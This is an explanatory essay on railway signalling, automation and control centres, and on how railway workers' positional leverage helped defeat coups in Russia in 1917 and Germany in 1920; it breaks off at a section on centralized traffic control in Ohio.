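# Central control rooms, driverless trains and the leverage of transport workers

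## How trains are controlled and why railway workers can stop them

A train cannot swerve, and at speed it often needs more distance to stop than its driver can see. Railways therefore rely largely on people outside the train to decide when it may move. A dispatcher (in Britain, a signaller) decides where and when each train goes and gives it permission to move. Others set the points, supply the current, inspect the rails and make repairs. Well into the twentieth century, most of these people worked beside the track, a few at each station or signal box, and a train on a long journey needed a great many of them to cooperate.

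This arrangement gave railway workers unusual leverage. They have used it mostly in disputes over pay and hours, but also to stop governments and to help defeat coups in Russia in 1917 and Germany in 1920. Since the 1920s, railways have moved control of trains into fewer and fewer rooms, automated driving on some lines, and recently begun using AI for some of the dispatchers' decisions. How much leverage each change removed, and from which workers, depends on which jobs are still needed to keep trains moving.

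### One train from A to B

Suppose an electric passenger train is due to leave A for B at eight in the morning, passing a junction on the way. Months earlier, a planner gave it a slot in the timetable, and someone has since assigned it carriages and a crew. Before it can leave, the dispatcher has to give permission, once sometimes by a written train order and now usually by a green signal or a message on a screen in the cab. Someone also has to set the route by moving the points (switches in America) at the junction so that they lead to B, and locking them there. A British signaller does both jobs, whereas an American dispatcher a century ago gave the orders and relied on other people along the line to throw the switches.

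On board, the driver controls speed and braking, and a guard may look after the doors and passengers. A freight train needs workers to load it, couple the wagons and uncouple them at the other end.

A separate control room manages the electricity supply. Under *GERT8000-HB16* (2026), a handbook in the British railway rule book, an electrical control operator switches off the overhead supply when live wires put someone in danger. This normally affects every line between two neutral sections, which are dead stretches of wire that separate one electrical feed from the next. Every electric train in between loses power, but diesel trains could keep running.

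That leaves maintenance and recovery from faults. Britain has about 500,000 signalling assets that need maintaining, according to the trade magazine Rail Engineer, and many of them are exposed to the weather. When one fails, a technician usually has to go and find it.

The Office of Rail and Road (ORR), which regulates Britain's railways, treats much of this list as safety-critical work: driving, dispatching trains, signalling, operating level crossings, passing on messages about train movements and coupling wagons. Its guide also covers the competence, fitness and fatigue of the people who do it. An employer can't lawfully replace a missing signaller with just anyone.

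These jobs differ in how soon a worker's absence affects the trains. If the planner stays at home, today's train still runs to the existing timetable. If the maintenance staff stay at home, it probably runs today and tomorrow, then less and less reliably as faults pile up. Without a driver, the train doesn't leave A, and without a signaller, it gets no further than the first signal that needs a human decision.

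### Blocks, interlockings and the fail-safe principle

Railways keep trains apart by dividing the line into blocks. The American signalling rules, *Part 236* of the Code of Federal Regulations (2026), define a block as a length of track with fixed limits that trains may use only as signals allow. No train may enter an absolute block while another is inside.

Railways commonly detect trains by making the rails part of an electric circuit. A small current runs along one rail and back along the other, keeping a relay energised. While the relay is energised, the signal at the entrance to the block can show green. When a train enters the block, its wheels and axles connect the two rails, so the current bypasses the relay. The relay then releases, and the signal changes to its most restrictive setting, normally red. A broken rail or a dead battery has the same effect because it cuts off the current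 to the relay. American rules also require the most restrictive setting when a set of points in the block has not closed properly.

Railway signalling follows the fail-safe principle, which the rules call the closed-circuit principle. Designers use current to permit movement, so if a fault cuts the current, the signals go to danger and trains may not proceed.

Junctions need another safeguard, because a signaller could clear two trains onto the same piece of track or move the points under a passing one. Interlocking equipment prevents unsafe combinations of signals and points, whoever is at the controls. In old signal boxes this consisted of steel bars that blocked one lever once the signaller had pulled another. Relays and then computers took over the same logic. A refinement called approach locking applies when a signaller clears a signal but changes their mind as a train gets close. The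 signal goes back to red at once, but the points ahead stay locked for a fixed time in case the train can't stop.

So an angry or untrained person at the control panel can hold trains at red and send them to the wrong places, but ordinarily can't use the panel to make them collide. This protection depends on people installing and testing it correctly. *Signalling system evolution and historical context*, published by the British regulator, uses the term "wrong side failure" for the rare fault that leaves a signalling system in an unsafe state. Its example is the crash at Clapham Junction in December 1988, where faulty wiring had stopped a signal from going to red.

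### Why stopping is easy and running is hard

The fail-safe principle makes every railway easy to stop, a side effect its designers presumably didn't think of as political. Network Rail runs most of Britain's track and signals, and its *Signals explained* (2018) says that what passengers hear announced as a signal failure is usually a loss of information. The equipment no longer has data on where a train is, or on the state of the track ahead, and without that data it cannot permit any movement. Network Rail's *Signals and points failure* explains that if the power fails and a signal goes dark, drivers know not to pass it. Someone who wants to halt traffic can therefore often do so by leaving a signal at red and going home.

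A train can run only if each block of track is clear, each set of points is in place, the current is on, and a trained driver is willing to go. One refusal at any of these stages is enough to stop the train, even if everyone else cooperates.

If a journey needs twenty people who decide independently, and each is 90% likely to cooperate, the chance that all twenty cooperate is 0.9 to the power of 20, or about 12%. If it needs only three, the chance is about 73%. Real railway workers don't decide independently, since they belong to unions and watch each other, and managers can sometimes stand in for them. Even so, a journey that needs fewer people is less likely to be stopped by a refusal, which is the basic reason why concentrating control ought to help anyone who wants to move a train against the wishes of the staff.

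When the normal system is down, railways can still move trains by fallback working, which is slow and usually needs more people on the ground. If the locking at an American interlocking breaks and no equivalent protection exists, *Part 236* forbids trains to pass until someone has spiked, clamped or blocked every set of points on the route in position. Trains may then run only at restricted speed, which *49 C.F.R. Subpart G* defines as slow enough to stop within half the distance the driver can see, and never above 20 miles per hour. Network Rail likewise often secures failed points in one position to keep a line open. Trains queue behind one another while technicians travel to the broken component, and Network Rail warns that getting them all moving again is "not necessarily a quick fix".

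Being able to stop trains is different from being able to make them run where one wants. An electrical control operator can stop a great deal of traffic by cutting the current but has almost no power to make it move, because restoring the current doesn't clear any signals. A driver can stop one train and whatever queues up behind it, but can't properly take it past a red light. A signaller can hold every train for miles around but can't move one whose driver has gone home. Anyone who argues that seizing a control centre is enough to run a railway therefore has to show that it gives the power to move trains as well as stop them.

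### What automation removes from the train

Automation has gone furthest in the driver's job, especially on metros. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2025) maintains the standard that defines the grades of automation (GoA) from 0 to 4. Europe's Rail, the European Union's railway research body, describes grades 1 to 4 by who is on the train and what they still have to do. At grade 0, the driver must ensure both a safe route and a safe distance from other trains, according to Intelligent Transport's *Automated Metros*. The usual example is a tram in street traffic.

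| Grade | Who is on board | Human task that disappears | Human tasks that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, on sight | Driver | None | All driving, including keeping clear of other trains by eye |
| 1, manual with protection | Driver | Sole responsibility for avoiding a collision: equipment can apply the brakes | Starting, controlling speed, stopping, doors |
| 2, semi-automatic | Driver | Controlling speed and stopping at stations | Starting the automatic driving, watching the track, often the doors, taking over when something goes wrong |
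| 3, driverless | Attendant | Driving from a cab, watching the track, starting the train | Often the doors, taking over in an emergency |
| 4, unattended | Nobody needed | All remaining work on board | Control room, power supply, maintenance, rescuing a failed train |

Moving from grade 1 to grade 2 changes the driver's leverage less than one might expect. ERA's *Automatic Driving (AD)*, part of a drivers' manual from the EU Agency for Railways, leaves the driver few duties once the system is engaged: skipping a stop on instruction, correcting the train's position at a platform, and working the doors if asked to. The driver is no longer responsible for the train's movement, but only the driver can engage the system. The job therefore takes much less skill day to day, yet drivers can still keep a train from running by refusing to engage the system. A replacement might need less practice, though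 not necessarily much less training, since somebody still has to take over when the automation fails.

At grade 3, the power to stop trains passes from the driver to the attendant, if the train can't leave without one. On the Docklands Light Railway in London, attendants close the doors, and Community of Metros' *Research* notes that the formal grades assume any staff member on board does a necessary task like this. But where an attendant rides along mainly to reassure passengers, the line could keep running during an attendants' strike.

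Unattended operation (grade 4) removes what the International Association of Public Transport, UITP (2021), calls the constraint of "one train-one employee". When every train needs a driver, operators have a reason to run long trains, because they make each driver's shift more productive. Without drivers, operators can run short trains more often without adding staff for each extra train. UITP's *Automated metros* counted 80 such lines in 48 cities at the end of 2020, about 8% of the world's metro network by length. Europe's main lines are much less automated. Trains on a section of London's Thameslink route have had automatic driving since 2018, but the driver is still in the cab. The Europe's Rail demonstration of grades 3 and 4 used one pilot train on a section of line in the Czech Republic.

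The grades cover only what happens on the train. Counting drivers is a poor way to find out who can stop a railway, because a railway with a driver in every cab can still control hundreds of miles of track from one building, and a metro with no staff on board still depends on the people in its control room.

### Positional power

Sociologists call this kind of leverage positional power. Workers have it because of where they sit in a system, regardless of their number. The American labour economist John Dunlop saw wildcat strikes first-hand as an official of the National War Labor Board during the Second World War. In 1949, before the term existed, he wrote that successful unions had needed members in a strategic position, and that "strategic" did not mean skilled.

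The Italian sociologist Luca Perrone tried to measure how far a strike in one industry would disrupt the others. His work, which includes *Positional Power and Propensity to Strike* (1983), published after his death, used Italy's input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other. *In Search of Worker Strategy* (2023), by the labour writer Kim Moody, recounts that the results disappointed Perrone because workers' position had some effect on their wages but little on how often they went on strike. Moody suggests that for well-placed workers the threat of a strike may have been enough. That is plausible and fits the wage effect, but it also means that we can infer little about a group's strength from how rarely it strikes.

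Erik Olin Wright (2000), in *Working-Class Power, Capitalist-Class Interests, and Class Compromise*, drew the distinction between structural and associational power that most later writers use. Structural power comes simply from workers' location in the economic system, and associational power comes from their collective organisations, such as unions and parties. Beverly Silver (2003), in *Forces of Labor*, adopted Wright's division of structural power into two kinds. Workers have marketplace power when an employer would struggle to replace them, for instance because their skills are scarce. They have workplace power when they work at a key point where a local stoppage causes disruption far beyond it. In one of Silver's examples, a railway strike brings whole corporations to a standstill because they rely on just-in-time deliveries of parts.

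For railways this comes down to three things that decide a group's leverage:

- How much stops when the group refuses to work.
- How quickly somebody else can do the job.
- How well the group can act together.

The first two can move in opposite directions. Silver observes that the assembly line made workers easier to replace, by reducing the skill their jobs required, but also allowed a small number of them to shut an entire plant. A control centre could well have a similar effect. Each dispatcher can stop far more traffic than a worker in a country signal box could, but there are fewer dispatchers to replace or for a government to arrest.

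John Womack, a historian of Mexico whose interviews on strategy Moody reviews, thinks the first condition matters most. "Wherever things connect, that's where they're materially weakest", he argues, and workers' skill is irrelevant. Katy Fox-Hodess, who has studied dockworkers in Latin America, objects that position alone isn't enough, because dockers often can't use theirs effectively, or at all, where unions in general are weak. The objection seems right for railways too, since weakness in any one of the three conditions can undermine the other two. A signaller whose refusal would halt half a region has little leverage if a trained manager can take over within the hour, or if the signaller in the next seat carries on working.

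All of this literature is mainly about workers and employers, and the state is secondary. Fox-Hodess thinks the state is more likely to intervene the more strategic the industry is. Moody cites the Biden administration's move to deny American railway workers the right to strike. But a lawful government settling a pay dispute is in a very different position from someone who has just seized power and needs the railway to stay in power.

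An employer loses money every day that trains stand still, but can often afford to wait. It also has to obey safety law and expects to work with the same people after the dispute. Workers' leverage in a pay dispute therefore comes mostly from their ability to stop the trains, and managers can greatly weaken it by running a partial service.

A usurper needs a few particular trains within days, such as those carrying troops to the capital, and may not care about the rest of the timetable. A general standstill might even help him if it keeps loyal regiments away. But he depends on workers to run the trains he needs, and they can refuse without stopping any others. He can respond by putting a soldier with a rifle in the cab, ignoring the rule book and accepting risks that no railway manager would. Whether that gets the trains through depends on how many workers have to give in, how far apart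 they are, and whether his own men can replace them.

The same invention can therefore weaken workers against an employer but leave them nearly as strong as before against someone trying to seize power, or the reverse. When a railway moves a job from the lineside to a control room, or from a person to a machine, who can still refuse to work and so stop a train that someone powerful wants to run, and for how long?

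## Railway workers against coups: Russia in 1917 and Germany in 1920

Running a train across Russia in 1917 required the help of many people along the way. *The All-Russian Railroad Union and the Beginning of the General Strike*, a history of the railwaymen's part in the revolution of 1905, puts the 1905 workforce at over three-quarters of a million on some 40,000 miles of line, or about nineteen people per mile. The railwaymen's strike that October helped start a general strike that made the Tsar concede a national parliament, the Duma. Twelve years later a member of the Duma, a general and the Bolshevik party each tried to use the same network to take or keep power, with very different results.

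### Kornilov's trains

The Tsar abdicated in March 1917. By August a Provisional Government under Alexander Kerensky was sharing power uneasily with the soviets, the councils that workers and soldiers had elected. General Lavr Kornilov, the army's supreme commander, wanted to destroy the soviet in Petrograd, then the capital, and had already sent cavalry towards the city. Kerensky dismissed him. On 27 August (9 September in the Western calendar), Kornilov told the cavalry's commander, General Krymov, to continue to Petrograd and occupy it.

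Krymov's force, made up of the Third Cavalry Corps and the "Savage Division" of horsemen from the Caucasus, was travelling by rail. By 28 August its trains stretched over hundreds of kilometres of the main lines to the capital, according to the historian Alexander Rabinowitch in *Bolsjevikernas maktövertagande*, the Swedish edition of his 1976 book *The Bolsheviks Come to Power*.

On the 27th, the railway union's executive committee, known as Vikzhel (short for its Russian name), had set up a bureau to oppose Kornilov. The next day it telegraphed key points across the network, telling staff to hold back suspicious telegrams and to report the size and destination of any troops they distrusted. Staff could stop those troops by any means, including obstructing wagons, leaving their posts and, if necessary, tearing up the track. Kerensky and the soviets' national executive sent similar orders.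 A stationmaster who defied Kornilov was therefore obeying the lawful government, which must have made the choice easier.

Units of the Savage Division got closest to Petrograd, reaching Vyritsa, about 60 kilometres away, on the evening of 28 August. They found wagons full of timber blocking their path. Railway workers had also torn up several kilometres of rail. On the line from the west, staff at Narva held up the Ussuri Mounted Division for about seven hours. It reached Yamburg that night but could go no further because the track ahead was blocked and broken.

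In Leon Trotsky's more colourful account in *The History of the Russian Revolution*, troop trains turned up on the wrong lines, artillery ended up in dead ends, and staffs lost touch with their units. Telegraphists held up Kornilov's orders or sent copies to the defence committee in Petrograd. By the end, parts of Krymov's force stood in the stations, sidings and branch lines of eight railways.

Trotsky is a partisan source. He was a leading Bolshevik who wanted to show that ordinary workers had beaten the generals, and he spent the crisis in a Petrograd prison. He writes that trains were misrouted "in a mysterious way", but does not identify a single train or the person who misdirected it. Some of the misrouting could have been ordinary confusion, and Rabinowitch's account suggests that the force was already badly spread out before any railway worker interfered.

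Trotsky does, however, quote General Krasnov, a monarchist whom Kornilov's side had appointed to command the Third Cavalry Corps. Krasnov had no reason to flatter railwaymen. In the passages of his memoir that Trotsky chose, he complains that even regimental commanders didn't know exactly where their squadrons were, and that the men had no food or forage. He writes that eighty-six squadrons should have struck Petrograd, but only a brigade and eight weak squadrons did. His account is good evidence that the force was broken up, but weaker evidence about who broke it up.

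The telegraph probably mattered as much as the track. At Vyritsa, the Savage Division's officers could not communicate properly with Krymov, headquarters or the rest of their division. In the capital, conspirators were waiting for a coded message before staging a fake Bolshevik riot, and two of them set off towards Luga to look for Krymov. According to Rabinowitch, the message went out on the morning of 29 August and arrived that evening, too late for the riot to help.

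### What bayonets could get at Luga

Krymov was travelling with the First Don Cossack Division, which began to reach Luga, on the line from Pskov, on the evening of 27 August. In Trotsky's account, the railway workers refused to move the troop trains and said that they had no locomotives. When Kornilov's order to advance arrived, Krymov demanded locomotives within half an hour, under threat of bayonets. He got them after some delay, but the trains still couldn't leave because the line ahead was damaged and so full of wagons that clearing it would take at least twenty-four hours.

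Rabinowitch confirms most of this. Railway workers and the local soviet at Luga held back rolling stock, wrecked bridges and track, and cut Krymov's communications. He doesn't mention the half-hour ultimatum, so that detail rests on Trotsky's account.

If Trotsky's account is right, Krymov's threat worked on the people in front of him. They had only pretended to be short of locomotives, and could stop pretending within half an hour. But nobody at Luga could clear the line that quickly. Krymov also needed help from people at stations he had not reached. Posting soldiers at every station to repeat the threat would have used up his force, and he would still have had to rely on hostile staff for information about the track ahead.

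Kornilov's side had expected some of this. Vladimir Voitinsky, a government commissar at the time, writes in *Rise and Fall of Democracy in Russia*, part of his memoirs, that the planners remembered how railwaymen had stopped the Tsar's train that March. They sent a railway engineering battalion ahead of the corps with all the equipment it needed. Trotsky's claim that the plotters had foreseen nothing seems unfair on this point.

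Kornilov had brought a battalion of engineers, the equivalent of replacement workers in a strike. They could presumably relay rails and drive locomotives, but they would have struggled to do so on several lines at once while local people who knew the railway better undid their work a few miles further on. Trotsky remarks that the generals had got used to thinking of transport as a technical question and now found that it was a political one. The battalion fits that description, since it was a technical answer to the possibility that people would refuse.

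### Obstruction and persuasion

Krymov's men were cavalry, so if torn-up track had been their only problem, they could have unloaded their horses and gone on by road. Rabinowitch says that Krymov considered marching the rest of the way but gave up the idea because the Luga garrison, some 20,000 strong, would have resisted by force, and the Cossacks would not have fought it.

Voitinsky's evidence suggests that the Cossacks' reluctance was the deeper problem. On 30 August (12 September in the Western calendar) he and another commissar, Stankevich, drove out from Petrograd. *Rise and Fall of Democracy in Russia* describes them meeting the Luga garrison on the road, falling back to join the defenders of the capital, and then finding Luga apparently deserted. Local peasants told them that the corps's scouts had come near the town two days earlier but had not entered it. This is hard to reconcile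 with Rabinowitch's picture of the garrison crowding around the Cossacks' trains, although Trotsky says that Krymov pulled his men back several versts (a verst is about two-thirds of a mile) on the evening of the 28th. In *Stormy Passage*, the full memoir, an old man at the hamlet where the corps had its headquarters reports that about a hundred Cossacks had left at dawn, ahead of their generals. They had gone away from Petrograd, although there was nobody in Luga to stop them from entering the town.

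The troops had changed their minds mostly because people talked to them. Soldiers, workers and town councillors walked along the stationary trains at Luga and argued with the Cossacks through the windows. Nearly a hundred sailors who had once served with the Savage Division as machine-gunners went to Vyritsa to speak to their old comrades. A Muslim delegation also came, including a grandson of Shamil, who had led the Caucasian resistance to the Tsars. According to Trotsky, officers had told the division that German agents were behind a rebellion in Petrograd. The visitors had just come from the city and could tell the men that there was no rebellion. In some units of the Ussuri division, Rabinowitch says, reading Kerensky's proclamation aloud was enough.

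On 30 August the Savage Division's soldiers hung a red flag on their headquarters and arrested the commandant when he objected. Some of the Don Cossacks were ready to arrest Krymov. He went to Petrograd under a promise of safety, quarrelled with Kerensky and shot himself the next day. Rabinowitch found no skirmishes between the two sides.

Persuasion probably broke Kornilov's force, and the railway workers provided the time for it. They held his soldiers in place for about two days, hungry and out of touch with their commanders, beside people who wanted to talk to them. Without that delay, the units at Vyritsa might have reached the capital by the night of the 28th, before most of the delegations had set out. They might well have lost there anyway. Trotsky gives the Savage Division only 1,350 fighters, 600 of them without rifles, and the city had a hostile garrison and thousands of newly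 armed workers. Lewis Siegelbaum, in his short essay *Kornilov Affair*, names the railwaymen alongside the garrison and the armed workers as the key defenders, which seems about right.

The railway workers didn't need much direction. In Rabinowitch's judgement, the decisive moments came too quickly for anyone to coordinate the resistance, even around Petrograd. Only two of Vikzhel's forty members were Bolsheviks, and Trotsky himself says that the workers were well ahead of the committee. The workers also had their own reasons to resist, since Kornilov's programme included martial law on the railways. Those who blocked the line at Vyritsa with timber wagons could still have done so if plotters had arrested all of Vikzhel's members on 27 August.

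### Bublikov's telegram

Six months earlier, seizing the centre of the railway system had seemed to work. On 28 February 1917 Petrograd's garrison was in mutiny, and a committee of the Duma was hesitantly beginning to claim power. Alexander Bublikov, a railway company chairman and member of the Duma, persuaded the Duma's reluctant president to let him take over the Ministry of Ways of Communication, which ran the railways. He collected some soldiers in the street and arrived at the ministry at about three in the afternoon.

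The fullest account is *Memoirs of the Russian Revolution* (1919) by George Lomonossoff, a railway engineer whom Bublikov summoned that evening to help him. Bublikov put guards on the exits, arrested the head of the railway department and confined the minister to his home. He then used the railway telegraph to tell every station in Russia that the old power had fallen, that the Duma's committee had replaced it, and that traffic must continue "with redoubled energy". Another telegram banned military trains within 250 versts (about 165 miles) of Petrograd.

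Lomonossoff thought the first telegram played a decisive role. By the morning of 1 March, he writes, everyone in Russia who lived near a railway knew there had been a revolution and believed the Duma had made it. He also calls the announcement a falsification, because the Duma's committee did not then have the power Bublikov claimed for it. In his view, the bluff prevented even "a shadow of counter revolution" in many places.

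Bublikov needed the workers' cooperation to take over the national railway from one building, and he won it by telegram at a moment when they were unusually easy to persuade. He asked very little of them. They were to keep running the trains, which they would have done anyway, and to accept that a government many of them disliked had gone. They also learned from the telegram that everyone else was hearing the same news, so nobody had to be the first to disobey the Tsar.

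He also needed people to send it. One of those who joined him in the street was a railway bookkeeper called Rulevsky, whose political connections helped to win over the telegraphists. Senior officials put up little resistance. Several line managers were ill or had stopped answering the telephone, and their deputies took Lomonossoff's orders. When Lomonossoff asked an assistant superintendent of the Moscow line about the employees' attitude, the man replied, "All on the side of the Duma." In August, Kornilov also had a headquarters and a telegraph, but the telegraphists did not want to pass on his orders.

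Bublikov's office ran into limits as soon as it tried to control particular trains. On 1 March the Duma told it to hold the Tsar's train at Bologoye, halfway to Moscow, but the train left for Pskov without waiting for permission. Bublikov ordered an official to block its path with goods trains, and the official refused until Lomonossoff and Rulevsky drew their revolvers. By then it was too late to stop the train, and gendarmes further along the line had arrested the disloyal railwaymen. The Tsar abdicated in Pskov on 2 March, but the railwaymen's part in this was much more confused than Kornilov's planners seem to have remembered.

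The office did better against General Ivanov, whom the Tsar's side had sent with several trainloads of decorated soldiers to put down the revolt. Early on 2 March Ivanov arrested the stationmaster at Vyritsa and set off towards the capital. One of Lomonossoff's assistants ordered workers to take up the rails ahead of him. The workers there found a better method. They removed parts of the switches, numbered them and sent them to Petrograd. Others derailed a goods train to cut Ivanov off from Gatchina, where about 20,000 troops had not joined the revolution.

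Ivanov arrested railway staff and threatened to shoot them. When the line's manager reported this, Lomonossoff told him to let the general go ahead and overturn at the first switch, though it was a pity about the engine driver. Ivanov turned back, and workers then removed the switches behind him as well. That night he demanded an extra locomotive. Lomonossoff gave him one but first had the water drained from both tenders, and the train stopped within five miles.

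As at Luga, a general with armed men could get a locomotive, but he couldn't tell whether it had enough water to go anywhere, and he had no railwaymen of his own to check.

The missing switches also blocked the revolution's own troops. General Potapov, who was defending Petrograd for the Duma, wanted to send troops out against Ivanov, and threatened to have Lomonossoff shot when he learned that they couldn't get through. Restarting the line took hours, although stopping the trains had taken only a telephone call and some spanners. The commandant would not allow repairs without a written order, and when he finally went to withdraw his guards, they arrested him and demanded an order with the Duma's seal.

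Bublikov's orders had less effect further from Petrograd. Lomonossoff admits that his office controlled little beyond the capital on one of the two lines, and nothing past Vyritsa on the other. At Pskov, the railway official in charge took his instructions from an army colonel and kept sending troop trains towards Petrograd. The stationmaster at Gatchina, with loyal troops around him, refused to remove his switches, while another railway official had obtained two machine guns and dug in near the depot with his workmen. All these places were on the same telegraph network, but whether the staff obeyed depended on what they wanted and on whose soldiers were nearby.

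Lomonossoff presents himself as the hero of his story, so he may overstate his role. But he made his notes soon after the events, chose not to revise them, and records many of his failures. Bublikov didn't think that the railway had made the revolution safe. Trotsky quotes him as writing later that one disciplined division from the front could have crushed it. Several trainloads of soldiers did get as far as Luga, where the garrison talked them into changing sides.

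### Vikzhel against the Bolsheviks

The railway union looked very strong after the Kornilov affair. *Russia's Railwaymen, July-October 1917* (1965) describes it as the largest labour association in revolutionary Russia and by far the best placed, since its members carried grain to cities close to famine and soldiers to a collapsing front. A stoppage of a few days could have done enormous damage.

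That made the power to stop trains awkward to use. In late September the railwaymen struck for higher pay but let military and munitions trains through, according to *Russia*, a press telegram from Petrograd preserved by Papers Past. Vikzhel soon called the strike off, though some local branches resisted. *Russia's Railwaymen, July-October 1917* argues that ending the strike so early did much to turn members against their leaders. It suggests that resistance was widespread but could not estimate its extent, because the archives were not open to all and the documents released by Soviet editors gave only a partial account.

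On 25 October the Bolsheviks seized power in Petrograd. Vikzhel declared itself against rule by any single party and took control of the railways. It demanded a coalition of all the socialist parties, from the Bolsheviks to the moderates, and warned that Petrograd would get no supplies if the new government attacked railway workers. It also blocked troop movements and threatened a general rail strike from midnight on 29 October unless the parties agreed to negotiate.

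The Bolsheviks were fighting for control of Moscow, and Kerensky had reached Gatchina with troops from the front, so both sides needed trains. Both sent delegates to the talks, which began on the night of the 29th. The union came closer to choosing a government than any other railway union in these cases. Lev Kamenev, who led for the Bolsheviks, was prepared to consider a government in which his party had no majority, and even one without Lenin and Trotsky.

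Kerensky's advance then failed, the Bolsheviks won Moscow, and Lenin, who had never wanted a deal, got his party to set conditions that the others could not accept. The talks continued until mid-November. Vikzhel settled for much less than it had asked for: three government posts for the Left Socialist Revolutionaries, a radical party close to the Bolsheviks, and the transport ministry for one of its own former members.

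In August the railwaymen had needed to stop only a few trains for a few days, on behalf of a government that most of them preferred to Kornilov. Now Vikzhel wanted to make two armed camps share power, and carrying out its main threat would have hurt everyone in the cities, including its members' families. Such a threat is most frightening before anyone carries it out, and Lenin could send negotiators, wait for better news from Moscow and see whether the union would let Petrograd starve. Vikzhel was also trying to stay neutral when many railwaymen were not. After September, its leaders could hardly have been certain how many of them would answer a strike call.

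The Bolsheviks targeted this weakness. When the union's national congress met, they encouraged its left wing to walk out and set up a rival executive, known as Vikzhedor, which the government then favoured. In March 1918 the government dissolved Vikzhel by decree. The trains still needed as many drivers, switchmen and telegraphists as before, but the Bolsheviks only had to replace the committee that could have called them out on strike together.

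### The Kapp Putsch

In Germany, the government had ordered a naval brigade of about 5,000 men to disband. Early on 13 March 1920, the brigade marched into Berlin before anyone could stop it and occupied the government district. Wolfgang Kapp, a right-wing politician, declared himself chancellor. The army's leaders had refused to fire on fellow soldiers, so President Ebert and most of his ministers had already left for Dresden, leaving behind a call for a general strike.

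German History in Documents and Images records that by 15 March traffic in Berlin had stopped and the electricity, gas and water were off. Kapp gave up on the 17th. The account credits the trade unions as a whole with paralysing the city and doesn't single out the railway staff. The railway workers' strike mattered, but it was part of a general shutdown, and blocking troop trains was less useful against a brigade that had already arrived on foot.

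The government Kapp had deposed could still travel by rail, as Arnold Brecht (1966), an official in the chancellery, describes in *Arnold Brecht on the Kapp Putsch in 1920*. The rebels had taken over every main station in Berlin except the Anhalt station, where Brecht caught a train to Dresden. The ministers doubted the local general's loyalty, so they then moved on to Stuttgart. They travelled overnight on the scheduled train, sleeping in their seats, and changed in the morning.

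The civil servants resisted more quietly. Before Kapp's people arrived, Brecht put the chancellery's metal stamps in his overcoat, because he remembered how unconvincing the decrees of 1918 had looked without them. When a man with two grenade-carrying soldiers asked whether he would work for the chancellor, Brecht answered that he already did, and that he knew only Chancellor Bauer. Most senior ministry officials also stayed loyal, and the Reichsbank, Germany's central bank, refused to pay the putschists.

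Brecht gives equal weight to three causes of the collapse: the putsch had little substance, the workers resisted it, and most of the senior officials refused to serve it. He was one of those officials, so he may overstate their role, but it would be hard to weigh the causes more precisely because the events overlapped within five days. Kapp held the government buildings but could not get the clerks or the workers to do what he needed.

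According to the introduction to Brecht's account, the unions and the Independent Social Democrats continued the strike until 22 March, five days after Kapp had given up, to press demands on the government they had just saved. This weakened the government.

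## Centralized traffic control in Ohio and the end of the station telegrapher

Kornilov's orders had to pass through telegraphists who could delay them or copy them to his enemies. American railways in the 1920s depended on station telegraphers in much the same way, until the New York Central worked out how to run a busy stretch of line without them. The company had too many trains for a single track and didn't want to pay for a second one. Its managers don't seem to have been thinking about strikes or coups.

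### Working by train order

Most of the American network was single track, so trains travelling in opposite directions had to meet at a siding, where one waited while the other went by. The timetable fixed these meeting places and laid down which train had priority. If everything ran on time, crews could manage with the timetable alone. When a train was late, or the railway wanted to run one that wasn't in the timetable, the dispatcher issued a train order:

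1. The dispatcher chose a new meeting place and telegraphed it (in later years, telephoned it) to operators at stations that the trains had not yet reached.
2. Each operator wrote the order out on thin copying paper and repeated it back, so that the dispatcher and the other operators could catch mistakes.
3. The dispatcher declared the order complete and gave the time.
4. The operator set a signal to tell the approaching crew that an order was waiting, then handed over the paper. If the train didn't stop, a crew member grabbed it from a hoop or fork on the way past.
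5. The operator reported when the train had gone by, which was how the dispatcher knew where it was.

At the siding, the train usually had to stop again while somebody threw the points by hand.

An uncooperative operator could disrupt traffic at almost every stage. Reports came in late even when nobody meant any harm. According to *Centralized Traffic Control*, a wartime account of the Union Pacific's line across the Mojave Desert, some operators let considerable time pass before reporting a train, and the dispatcher had to plan where trains would meet using incomplete and inaccurate information. An operator who wanted to obstruct traffic could presumably have done the same and claimed to have been busy. An operator could also refuse to copy an order, or leave the signal at stop and go home, and the train would wait until someone resolved the problem.

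Refusing to handle train orders did not stop all traffic, because the timetable already authorized scheduled trains to run. A train outside the timetable, known as an extra, was not allowed on the line without a train order. Troop trains would normally have been extras, so operators had the most leverage over the trains a usurper would need. He could have tried to get round them by putting his soldiers on ordinary passenger trains, which is how Ebert's ministers reached Stuttgart in 1920.

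### One machine at Fostoria

The New York Central carried coal towards the Great Lakes on a 40-mile stretch of single track in Ohio, between Stanley and Berwick. Brinkworth, the division superintendent, writes in *Results of Centralized Control on N. Y. C* that the line handled 40 to 45 trains a day in 1926. Moving them took more than 150 train orders a day, or between three and four for each train. Management believed the line had almost reached its limit.

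In 1925 the Missouri Pacific installed power-operated points and controlled signals on 50 miles of line near Kansas City, but it divided the controls among several stations. According to *Economics of Modern Signaling*, an article in the trade journal Railway Signaling, fitting all the controls into one machine at a reasonable cost took a great deal of development work. The General Railway Signal Company succeeded, and in July 1927 the New York Central put the first centralized traffic control (CTC) system into service.

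The dispatcher now used a machine in Fostoria to work the points and signals at both ends of nine sidings. Signals between the sidings changed automatically as trains passed. The railway stopped using train orders and rules about which train had priority on the line, and it no longer needed the operators.

*Centralized Traffic Control* explains how a later machine worked, one that the Union Pacific installed at Las Vegas to control 171 miles of desert railway. Suppose a freight train has to wait in a siding for an express. The dispatcher can see both trains as small red lights on a diagram of the line. He turns one lever for the points at the near end of the siding and another for the signal, and presses a button. The machine then sends sixteen electrical pulses, some long and some short, down a pair of wires:

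- The first pulse claims the line, so that no other message can interfere.
- The next seven identify the place. Three of them are always long and four short, which allows 35 different addresses.
- Another seven carry the command for the points and the signal.
- The last one resets the equipment.

The points move, the signal clears, and equipment at the siding sends a similar message back to confirm it. Once the freight train is inside, the dispatcher puts the points back and clears the signal for the express. He then opens the far end of the siding to let the freight train out, and if he has timed the moves well, neither train stops.

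The interlocking equipment stayed beside the track. If a dispatcher requested an unsafe combination of switches and signals, the equipment did not carry out the command, and the lights on the panel did not change. Protection against collisions therefore did not depend on who was working the panel at Fostoria.

A crew could also still work the points by hand if a motor failed. Each power-operated set had a selector that disconnected the motor, and the railway put telephones at short intervals along the line so that crews could ask the dispatcher for permission first. The dispatcher's control over the points therefore depended partly on crews following the rule to ask, since they were beside the track with the lever and the dispatcher might be thirty miles away.

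### What the railway got for its money

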